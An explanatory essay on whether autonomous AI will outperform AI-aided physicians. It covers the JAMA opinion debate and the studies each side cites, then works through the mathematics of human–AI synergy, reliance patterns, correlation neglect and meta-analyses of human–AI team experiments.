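Meehl's formulas needed someone to collect the facts. Language models can question the patient themselves, so they could take over much more of a doctor's work. The health policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal Khosla argue that AI soon should in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article published in JAMA in August 2026. They say AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They predict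 that AI will be ready to do such work alone in some clinical settings, "maybe many", by 2030. John Whyte was replying to this article when he said that medicine is more than a collection of tasks.

Their more surprising claim is that AI alone will outperform doctors who use AI. Emanuel explained why in an interview reported by Southwick (2026) in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. If a program is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor checking 1,000 cases can correct only one mistake but could wrongly override any of the 999 right answers. As the program improves, the doctor has fewer mistakes to correct. Both sides cite experiments on whether real doctors do more harm than good in this way.

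In some tests, AI systems have diagnosed difficult cases more accurately than physicians. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while a group of 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians did, and its tests cost 19.1% less. But those physicians had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and internet they would normally consult on a difficult case, so the result is less impressive than it looks.

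*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, sets out eight comparisons in a supplement, with the weaknesses of each. Four of them show the range:

| What the AI and the physicians did | AI | Physicians | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the right diagnosis first after a text chat with a patient actor (159 scenarios) | 78% | 66% | The physicians weren't used to text chat |
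| Produced an appropriate treatment plan at the first of several visits by a patient actor (100 scenarios) | 95% | 72% | Text chat again, with no patient chart to review |
| Diagnosed emergency patients in a simulation built from old records (311 cases) | 87.8% | 78.1% | Discharge summaries supplied the patient's side of the dialogue |
| Gave a second opinion on real emergency-room cases (76 cases) | 67.1% | 55.3% | Text only, with no scans or other images |

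The AI did better in every row, but most of the evidence comes from actors or from written cases, in which somebody has already decided which facts to include. According to the comment, such results don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. The comment also cites a test of 31 language models on real requests for specialist advice, in which recommendations had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Models with more medical knowledge were only somewhat safer.

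On the other hand, the models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are much stronger, so the percentages probably understate how well AI would now do on the same tests. But they don't measure how much of that ability would carry over to a confused patient in a noisy emergency room.

Two studies cited in support of the article involved real patients. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those who did so with physicians. The other study, by Zeltzer and colleagues, covered 461 online visits. An AI questioned each patient and recommended treatment before a physician saw them, and its recommendations scored higher than the physicians'. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to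 be the same study. The patients mostly had simple respiratory or urinary complaints, the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases, and the doctors who scored the recommendations were not blinded. The study is good evidence that AI can handle routine complaints, but it provides little evidence about how AI would handle complaints such as chest pain.

Emanuel agrees that few of the studies took place in real clinics. He told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment holds back the testing. In the cardiologist Eric Topol's view, the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven". A few recent studies also found that physicians did as well as AI or better, including on cases with unusual features.

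Some of the article's authors stand to make money if it is right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary-care company. His father, Vinod Khosla, was an early investor in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm that invests in healthcare, and that a press release wrongly described the opinion article as a peer-reviewed study. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, an earlier piece on the Khosla Ventures site, Vinod Khosla disclosed that doctors supervise the AI at his son's start-up, the arrangement the JAMA article expects AI to surpass. None of this makes the trial results wrong, but it is a reason to examine closely which studies the authors chose and how they interpreted them. Doctors' associations also have an interest in the answer.

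### What the doctors replied

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, had predicted in a book that doctors using AI would give the best care and that AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". In his reply to the article, *On Straw Men and Doormen*, he conceded that AI will often beat doctors at diagnosis and treatment decisions when given a curated set of facts, and that doctors who intervene may get in the way. But he added that patients usually don't know which facts matter. He cited an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case to it than when it received the written case directly.

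Wachter's doormen come from a familiar business story. A hotel decides that its doorman's job is to open the door, and replaces him with an automatic door. It then discovers that he also called taxis, recognised regular guests and kept trouble out. Wachter worries that a list of five cognitive tasks leaves out much of what patients get from a doctor.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), which Wachter published in September. They say the Oxford participants were describing someone else's symptoms. One participant read that the patient had the worst headache of their life but told the AI about a "bad headache", which a person in that much pain would not do. Emanuel and Baker-Butler point instead to Google's AMIE system, which drew out the patient's complaint well in 97% of simulated consultations, compared with 50% for physicians.

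The AMIE patients were actors who were also describing symptoms they didn't have, which weakens this answer. If pretending makes the Oxford study unreliable, it casts some doubt on AMIE's scores too. The study of 461 online visits is a better reply because those patients were describing their own illnesses. Wachter himself now expects AI to learn to pick out the important facts from a messy case, so this part of the disagreement may not last long.

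They reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anybody, whereas doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. They compare a doctor using AI to a person driving a car with automatic safety features, and say that such cars kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless ones would. The comparison is fair if AI is that much safer than a doctor with the same patients. A count of doctors' mistakes can't establish that, and Emanuel admitted to Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose. His remaining disagreement with Wachter is partly about values, because it depends on how much accuracy patients would give up for the other things a doctor does.

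The physician Sumant Ranji has a different objection, which applies even if AI does every task better. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he points out that decades of attempts to improve hospitals by measuring what staff do often improved the measured steps without making patients healthier. He also cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't change how often treatment failed. The AI in that trial advised clinicians, so the trial doesn't test AI on its own, but it does show why a higher score for choosing treatments is weak evidence of better health.

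The AMA takes a firmer line in its August framework, which gives doctors lasting responsibility for balancing risks and fitting decisions to the patient's circumstances and goals, however capable the technology becomes. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Owens (2026) reports that Whyte defended this position by asking whether you would want a language model to treat you for chest pain in an emergency room. Most people today would probably say no, but their preferences could change if trials showed that more patients with chest pain survived when treated by AI. Accountability is a stronger argument for the AMA's position because it doesn't depend on whether doctors or AI are more accurate.

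Other doctors share Emanuel's doubts about supervision but not his conclusion. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid lump harmless when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to needless treatment, but overriding it means extra paperwork, a worried patient, and a risk of harm if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on the doctor as a failsafe shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. A hospital could respond by removing the doctor from the decision, but it could also demand a better tool or not use one.

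The argument has since reached national politics. In late September the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). The same week, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. Kennedy's claim, even if true, is about advice, and a patient who gets a second opinion still has a doctor and can choose what to do.

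### When there is no time to ask

Sometimes a person has no time to decide. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost track of their height or passed out in a hard turn. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which takes the controls.

The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and calculates whether the aircraft could still escape by rolling upright and pulling up hard. It waits until that escape is about to become impossible, later than an alert pilot would wait, then flies the manoeuvre and hands back control. The engineers ranked avoiding needless interference above preventing every crash, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. In 2016 a student pilot over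 Arizona blacked out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The jet dived towards the desert while the instructor called over the radio, and the system pulled it up.

A pilot can cancel the automatic pull-up, so formally the pilot has a veto. An unconscious pilot can't use it, so the program has full control for a few seconds. Hardly anyone objects, because the program does what the pilot would want and the pilot is the person it saves. Speed is a much less comfortable argument for an automatic missile battery, because a needless launch can bring down an airliner, while a needless pull-up usually wastes a few seconds of flying.

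### What the argument needs

Ground-collision avoidance is an easy case for letting a machine decide alone because the goal is measurable, people can check the outcomes, and the conditions are stable. The argument is weaker when any of these is missing.

Even a good measure can leave part of the goal undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues' program could rank defendants by their risk of missing court, but it couldn't determine how many people a city should jail to prevent one missed hearing. In the simulation, the program could be used to reduce missed hearings or to jail fewer people, and somebody had to choose between them.

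Checking outcomes becomes harder once the program is in charge. If it jails everyone above a certain risk, nobody finds out which of them would have returned to court, and retraining on later data won't reveal any mistakes. The New York test worked only because judges disagreed, so that some released the kind of defendant whom others jailed. A single consistent program would remove that disagreement, and with it the evidence needed to check the program. A court could release a few high-risk defendants at random to get that evidence, but if they harmed anyone, it would have trouble justifying their release to the victims.

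Conditions also change. In 2020 New York ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. A program trained on arrests from 2008 to 2013 would have been ranking a different group of defendants under different rules, so its past accuracy would have been a poor guide to how well it would do. The F-16's ground-avoidance system has less of this problem because terrain changes little.

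In medicine, adjusting insulin comes close to meeting all three conditions. Doctor and patient can agree on a target range for blood sugar, new readings arrive every day, and the program can correct most small errors at the next dose. Judging chest pain in an emergency room is much harder. The cause may be a heart attack or a strained muscle, a patient sent home may never report back, and a mistake can kill before anyone can learn from it.

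## When can a person and an algorithm together be more accurate than either?

Whether a person and an algorithm achieve synergy, meaning that they are more accurate together than either is alone, depends on how they settle their disagreements. Emanuel argued against having doctors check a very accurate program because, in every 1,000 answers, they would have one mistake to fix and 999 right answers to spoil. But a doctor who overrode only the wrong answer would leave no mistakes. For yes-or-no decisions, there is an exact test of whether a pair settles its disagreements well enough to achieve synergy.

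### Eight patterns of right and wrong

The test comes from *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026). A person gives a first answer, sees the AI's answer, and then makes the final decision. Each of these three answers can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations that researchers call *reliance patterns*. *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) had already used these patterns to measure how strongly AI advice influences the people who receive it.

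Suppose a radiologist and a program each read the same 1,000 scans. Both are right on 700, only the radiologist is right on 100, only the program is right on 150, and both are wrong on 50. Alone, the radiologist would get 800 right and the program would get 850. A referee who always sided with whichever was right would get 950.

Real people don't always choose correctly between their own answer and the program's. Suppose that after seeing the program's answers, the person keeps 60 of the 100 right answers that the program disputes and accepts 100 of the 150 corrections it offers.

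| Her first answer | Program | Final decision | What happened | Symbol | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The shared answer stands | *b* | 700 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | She drops a right answer they shared | *d* | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | She keeps her right answer | *k* | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | She gives up her right answer (overreliance) | *g* | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | She accepts a correction | *a* | 100 |
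| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She refuses a correction (underreliance) | *r* | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | She finds an answer they both missed | *f* | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The shared mistake stands | *n* | 50 |

The pair is right on 700 + 60 + 100 = 860 scans, ten more than the program alone, so this is synergy.

A hospital has to record her first answer, before she sees the program's advice, to fill in such a table. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) contrasts this approach with an older definition that counts accepting any wrong recommendation as overreliance. By that definition, all 50 scans in the bottom row would count as overreliance, even though she had got them wrong before she saw the advice. When her first answer matches the program's, nobody can tell whether she relied on the program or on her own judgment, so *Biased Minds Meet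 Biased AI* (2025) measures reliance only on the cases where the two answers differ.

### The two conditions for synergy

In the example, the radiologist overrides the program 110 times and is right 60 times. Campagner and colleagues call it *Human Correction* when more than half of the overrides are right (*k* > *r*). She also switches to the program's answer 140 times and is right 100 times. They call it *Algorithmic Correction* when more than half of the switches are right (*a* > *g*).

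Now suppose that she never changes an answer that the program shares, so *d* and *f* are both zero. Synergy then occurs exactly when both conditions hold, and simple counting proves it:

- The pair is right in *b* + *k* + *a* cases.
- The program is right in *b* + *a* + *r* cases. Subtracting this from the pair's score leaves *k* − *r*, so the pair beats the program exactly when *k* > *r*.
- The person alone is right in *b* + *k* + *g* cases. Subtracting this from the pair's score leaves *a* − *g*, so the pair beats the person exactly when *a* > *g*.

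In the example, the pair gets 60 − 50 = 10 more right answers than the program and 100 − 40 = 60 more than the radiologist. If she kept only 40 of her 100 disputed right answers, the pair would score 840, which is more than her 800 but less than the program's 850, so the result would be augmentation without synergy.

Overriding at random can't produce synergy here. The program is right in 150 of the 250 disagreements, so only 40% of random overrides would be right. For more than half of her overrides to be right, she must reject wrong advice at more than 1.5 times the rate at which she rejects right advice. In the first version she does, rejecting 60% of the wrong advice and a third of the right advice. In the second she rejects only 40% of the wrong advice, which isn't enough.

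This becomes harder as the program improves. Suppose a new version scores 950. Both are right on 770 scans, only she is right on 30, only the program is right on 180, and both are wrong on 20. If, when they disagree, she still rejects 60% of its wrong advice and a third of its right advice, she makes 18 good overrides and 60 bad ones, and the pair scores 908. The pair is more accurate than it was with the old program, but it no longer has synergy because the new program scores higher alone. Synergy is therefore a poor goal in itself. A hospital can use it to check whether the person adds accuracy to the program, but the pair that serves patients best may not have it.

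To beat Emanuel's program, the doctor must judge almost perfectly when to overrule it. If her first answer differs from the program's in 100 of the 1,000 cases and she is right in one of those, she beats the program only by keeping that one answer and accepting the program's in the other 99.

If the hospital knows whether the program or the radiologist is more accurate, it has to check only one condition. When the program is more accurate, any pair that beats the program also beats the radiologist, so that condition is Human Correction. The hospital can check whether more than half of her overrides were right, provided that it eventually learns the truth about those patients. When the radiologist is more accurate, the condition is Algorithmic Correction.

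Appropriate reliance, as usually measured, doesn't guarantee synergy. Campagner and colleagues define it as accepting right advice more often than refusing it (*a* > *r*), and rejecting wrong advice more often than accepting it (*k* > *g*). A radiologist who keeps 60 of her 100 disputed right answers and accepts 80 of the 150 corrections meets both standards, yet the pair scores 840, which is lower than the program alone. If she keeps 90 and accepts only 70, she fails the first standard because she refuses most of the good advice, but the pair scores 860 and beats the program. Synergy depends on whether her good overrides outnumber her bad ones, which is not part of either standard.

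Like accuracy, the test gives every mistake the same weight. In the version with 40 good overrides and 50 bad ones, suppose ten of the good ones catch cancers that the program missed, the other 30 spare healthy women a biopsy, and all 50 bad ones send healthy women for a biopsy. If a missed cancer is again 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, her good overrides prevent the harm of 520 unnecessary biopsies, while her bad ones cause 50 such biopsies. The pair is therefore much better for patients than the program alone, even though it is less accurate.

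### Changing an answer they share

People do sometimes change their minds after the program has agreed with them, perhaps because its explanation is so odd that they look again. The same subtraction covers these cases if *d* and *f* stay in the sums. Campagner and colleagues show that synergy then occurs exactly when

*k* − *r* > *d* − *f* and *a* − *g* > *d* − *f*.

The right-hand side is the number of shared right answers she spoils minus the number of shared mistakes she fixes. If she fixes 10 shared mistakes and spoils 5 shared right answers, the original pair's score rises from 860 to 865. If she fixes 10 but spoils 30, it falls to 840. There are 700 shared right answers and only 50 shared mistakes, so if she changed the same proportion of each, she would spoil 14 right answers for every mistake she fixed.

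These conditions, like the basic test for synergy, can be checked only once the right answers are known. To decide whether to override the program on the next scan, the radiologist needs to be more confident when she is right than when she is wrong, which psychologists call *metacognitive sensitivity*. Campagner and colleagues tested their framework on seven clinical datasets. They suggest training people on examples of the AI's errors to help them recognise when to override it.

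### Why confidence isn't enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no simple rule for settling disagreements between a person and an algorithm is safe, such as averaging their probabilities or going with whichever is more confident. This holds even when both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right.

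The obvious rules fail in this example. For each of 100 cases, two forecasters, A and B, give the probability that the answer is yes.

| Cases | A's forecast | B's forecast | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 90% | 90% | Yes in all 72 |
| 8 | 90% | 40% | No in all 8 |
| 8 | 40% | 90% | No in all 8 |
| 12 | 40% | 40% | Yes in 8, no in 4 |

A gives a probability of 90% in 80 cases, and the answer is yes in 72 of them, which is 90%. A gives a probability of 40% in the other 20 cases, and the answer is yes in eight of them, which is 40%. So A is perfectly calibrated, and B is too, because the table is symmetrical. If each answers yes whenever its probability is above 50%, each is right in 84 cases.

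When the two forecasters disagree, their forecasts of 90% and 40% average to 65%, so averaging gives yes. Trusting the more confident forecaster also gives yes, because 90% is further from 50% than 40% is. Both rules are wrong in all 16 disagreements and score 76, which is worse than either forecaster alone.

A's 90% is accurate only as an average over all the cases in which A gives that figure. Among those in which B gives 40%, the true figure is zero. We can therefore use calibration to decide how far to trust A on its own, but not how far to trust A when B disagrees.

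A more cautious rule, which answers yes only if both forecasts are above 50%, would score 92 here. But it fails in a mirror image of the table. In 72 of those cases, both forecasts are 10% and the outcome is always no. In the 16 cases where the forecasters disagree, one forecast is 10%, the other is 60%, and the outcome is always yes. In the remaining 12, both forecasts are 60% and the outcome is yes in four. The forecasters are again calibrated and each score 84, but the cautious rule scores 76.

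Peng and colleagues' theorem covers every fixed rule that turns forecasters' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no. They call a rule *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the least accurate forecaster, whatever the cases are like, which is a much weaker requirement than synergy. They prove that every reliable rule must follow the same forecaster every time, except possibly when another forecaster is completely certain.

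For any other rule, Peng and colleagues construct a situation in which it does worse than both A and B. If a rule doesn't always follow A, it must go against A on some combination of forecasts. They construct a set of cases in which that combination appears and the rule's answer is wrong, then add other cases so that everyone stays calibrated. On this set, the rule does worse than A and no better than B. They build a second set in the same way, using a combination on which the rule goes against B. When the two sets are mixed, the rule does worse than both.

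Certainty is an exception, because when a calibrated forecaster says 100%, the answer is always yes, whatever anyone else predicts. A hospital could therefore let the program decide and allow a doctor to overrule it only when she is certain, as she would be on seeing the broken leg in Meehl's example. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because her 95% might be far too high in the cases where the program disagrees. Doctors who say they are certain are sometimes wrong, so even this exception needs checking in practice.

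The theorem rules out a guarantee of synergy, but it doesn't make synergy impossible. Campagner and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as showing that synergy is generally impossible for uniform combining rules. Averaging may work well on most real scans, even if it fails on an invented set. The theorem also applies only to accuracy on yes-or-no decisions. If we score the probabilities by squared error, their average is never worse than the worst forecaster. And a radiologist who can look at the scan again has more information than the two probabilities. Guaranteeing synergy under the theorem's measure of accuracy requires such further information, and Peng and colleagues identify two kinds that have worked elsewhere: knowledge that the errors are independent, and data on how the two parties perform together.

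### Independent errors

Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and the jurors make their mistakes independently. For example, if three readers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time.

Agreement between just two parties can be strong evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among a million people, 1,000 have the disease. The doctor flags 700 of them, but also 9,990 healthy people, so a person she flags has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the AI's errors are independent of hers, both will flag 490 ill people and only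 about 100 healthy ones, so a person flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being ill. The two flags together might justify a risky treatment that neither could justify alone.

In practice people and AI often make the same mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who doesn't know how good an AI is and wants to be sure that using it will improve her forecasts. She can be sure if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. If they do, a guaranteed improvement exists only when

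*γ* < *δν*,

where *γ* is the largest overlap in errors she thinks possible, *δ* is the weakest link between the AI's forecasts and the truth that she thinks possible, and *ν* is the share of variation in her own forecasts that is noise. A very good forecaster has a *ν* close to zero, so even a small overlap in errors removes the guarantee. A poor forecaster can still be sure of gaining, but largely because she is poor. This is a guarantee of augmentation only, since Byun and Wilder compare the combination with the person alone.

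They then compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. On questions from prediction markets and published data series, the correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.96, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion. On predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.22. Part of this correlation is hard to avoid, because when something happens that everyone thought unlikely, everyone's forecast is too low. Telling the models to reason differently from people helped little. Across 12 combinations of instruction and task, the correlation turned negative only once, when the instruction was to take a contrarian view of the experiments. In that case, the combined forecast was only slightly better than the human one.

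### Data on joint performance

The alternative is to learn from past cases how the two parties' forecasts relate to each other and to the truth. A record of A's and B's 100 cases would show that the answer was always no when they disagreed, and usually yes when both forecast 40%. A rule based on that record would be right 72 + 16 + 8 = 96 times, while even a perfect referee between A and B would be right only 92 times. The rule does better because it reverses the answer A and B share in the last 12 cases, which corrects eight mistakes and introduces four new ones. The *d* − *f* term in the general condition measures this net gain.

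Several research groups have built statistical models that combine human and machine judgements. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, allowed for the different ways in which people and machines express confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts that approach and estimates from data how closely the two sets of judgements are correlated. Systems that learn when to hand over a case also need data on both human and machine judgements. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved that under some conditions the combination cannot be more accurate than both parties, and constructed examples in which it can. Peng and colleagues summarise this work as showing that each party must be better than the other on some of the cases.

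Such data can be expensive to collect and can go out of date. Byun and Wilder point out that a scientist can cheaply ask an AI to predict the results of hundreds of experiments, but has to run the experiments to find out whether the predictions were right. A hospital that replaces its program or hires a new radiologist can't assume that the old record still applies.

### Counting the same evidence twice

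Without that record, a person has to guess how far the AI's evidence overlaps with her own. *Correlation neglect* is the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as if it were separate. In the rare disease example, suppose the doctor and the AI are both reacting to the same shadow on the same scan, so they always flag the same patients. The AI's flag then adds nothing, and the patient's risk is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the two flags as independent will believe the risk is 83.1%.

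Amin and colleagues model a person estimating an unknown quantity from many small pieces of evidence, or cues. The AI has some cues that she lacks and some that she shares, and the overlap, *λ*, is the shared fraction of the AI's cues. A rational person would allow for the overlap, so the AI's advice could never make her less accurate on average. A person with correlation neglect adds the AI's evidence to her own at full weight, so she counts the shared cues twice.

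Let *τ*<sub>H</sub> and *τ*<sub>A</sub> be the strength of the person's and the AI's evidence, which grows with the number of cues, and let *τ*<sub>0</sub> be the strength of what everyone knew beforehand. Alone, the person has an expected squared error of 1/(*τ*<sub>0</sub> + *τ*<sub>H</sub>). With the AI and correlation neglect, it is

1/*T* + 2*λτ*<sub>A</sub>/*T*², where *T* = *τ*<sub>0</sub> + *τ*<sub>H</sub> + *τ*<sub>A</sub>.

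The first term is the error she would have if all the evidence were separate, and the second is the error added by the overlap. If less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers, its advice helps her however weak it is. If more than half does, weak advice makes her less accurate, and the advice helps only when *τ*<sub>A</sub> exceeds (2*λ* − 1)(*τ*<sub>0</sub> + *τ*<sub>H</sub>).

The table shows the expected squared errors for an overlap of 60%, with *τ*<sub>0</sub> and *τ*<sub>H</sub> both equal to 1. Lower values are better.

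| Strength of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, neglecting overlap | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A person who neglects correlation should ignore the weakest AI, work with the middle one, and leave the decision to the strongest. The range in which working together is best shrinks as the overlap grows, and in this example it disappears at 75% overlap.

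Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, it will inevitably do better alone than with a person who neglects correlation, but this depends on the person never learning to allow for the overlap. In the last column, the person with the AI does best in every row, though by only 0.003 with the strongest AI. Amin and colleagues propose training people to recognise shared evidence and training AI to predict what people miss.

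*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, tests a version of the model for yes-or-no decisions. It uses existing data from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language models. The workers were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with help. Workers helped by GPT-4o, the stronger model, were right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone. Workers helped by the weaker Llama-3.1-8b did about as well as that model alone.

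The workers' main problem was that they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, rather than that they double counted. The data ruled out the possibility that they completely ignored the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's. Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on each question. The rule would have raised the accuracy of the GPT-4o pairs by 2.6 points, still just short of GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because the workers could read the model's reasoning and judge whether it made sense.

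Distrust can also protect people from double counting, because someone who gives the AI little weight counts the shared evidence only slightly more than once. At the workers' level of trust, the model predicts that advice would make them less accurate only if the overlap exceeded about 86%. The measured overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. A radiologist and a program looking at the same mammogram probably share much more of their evidence than that, so double counting is a greater danger for them.

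## Do people with AI advice beat the AI in experiments?

People with AI advice usually do better than people without it. But when the AI is more accurate than people working alone, people with its advice usually do worse than the AI alone. It is mathematically possible for them to beat the AI in such cases, so these experiments measure how often they do.

### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments that measured how well a person alone, an AI alone and the two together performed the same task. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

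The experiments measured performance in different units, such as percentage correct or the size of an error. To combine the 370 results, Vaccaro and colleagues put them on a common scale, Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (*M*<sub>1</sub> − *M*<sub>2</sub>)/*s*

Here *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> are the average scores being compared, and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. *J* is a correction slightly below 1, because differences estimated from small samples tend to be too large. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of about five points.

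On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.64), so the experiments found augmentation. They did not find synergy, because people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If people alone averaged 70% on that test, these figures would put people with AI at about 76% and whichever was better alone at about 79%.

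Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies were more likely to be published if they showed a benefit over people alone, so the estimate of augmentation may be too high. They found no such signs for synergy. But results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the average poorly predicts the result in any particular hospital or court. Many experiments also measured only overall accuracy, which treats all mistakes as equally bad.

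The type of task made a difference. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When participants created something, such as a text or an image, they did better with the AI than either did alone (+0.19), though only 34 results came from such tasks and the gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, because the person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in routine parts. In most decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

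Most of the experiments predate generative AI, but newer evidence looks similar. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same group, gives +0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy. The old and new confidence intervals for synergy overlap, so the update doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI. It has 1,955 results for augmentation but only 171 for synergy, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. A hospital therefore can't use most published reports that AI "helps" people to find out whether people with AI do better than the AI alone.

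### Who is better alone

The average across all the experiments combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together beat either one alone (*g* = +0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the collection shows this with the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI:

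| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The figures fit this. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right on 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. Participants came close to 95% on the birds. But they could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject, and their changes brought accuracy below the AI's 73%.

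The same pattern appears in the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues used to test their conditions for synergy. In each, doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In the table, a good override means the doctor kept a right answer when the AI's was wrong, and a bad override means the doctor kept a wrong answer when the AI's was right.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Good overrides | Bad overrides |
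|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in endoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

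Synergy appeared only in the last three rows, where the doctors alone were better than the AI. In the other four rows, Human Correction failed because fewer than half of the doctors' overrides were right. The small-bowel doctors came closest, with 14 more wrong overrides than right ones out of 686.

Campagner and colleagues call this failure a *dominance trap*. They suggest that a much stronger AI can make people rely on it so heavily that they stop correcting its mistakes. But in their data, the doctors who failed to beat the AI mostly listened to it too little. In the four datasets without synergy, doctors kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI disagreed, but they also rejected 59% to 84% of its good corrections. The doctors assessing colorectal lesions kept only 64% of their right answers when the AI disagreed, yet they achieved synergy because they rejected just 23% of its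 good corrections.

Part of the trap is arithmetic, because a doctor whose habits don't change makes more bad overrides as the AI improves. The datasets also differ in other ways, since all four failures involved a simulated AI while the spinal and colorectal studies used real ones. The spinal result, a gain of nine points over the doctors alone, comes from only 288 decisions.

### Learning when to trust the AI

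Participants may have misjudged the AI because they had no chance to learn how good it was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and only ten of the 74 papers had any experimental condition in which participants were told whether their answers were right.

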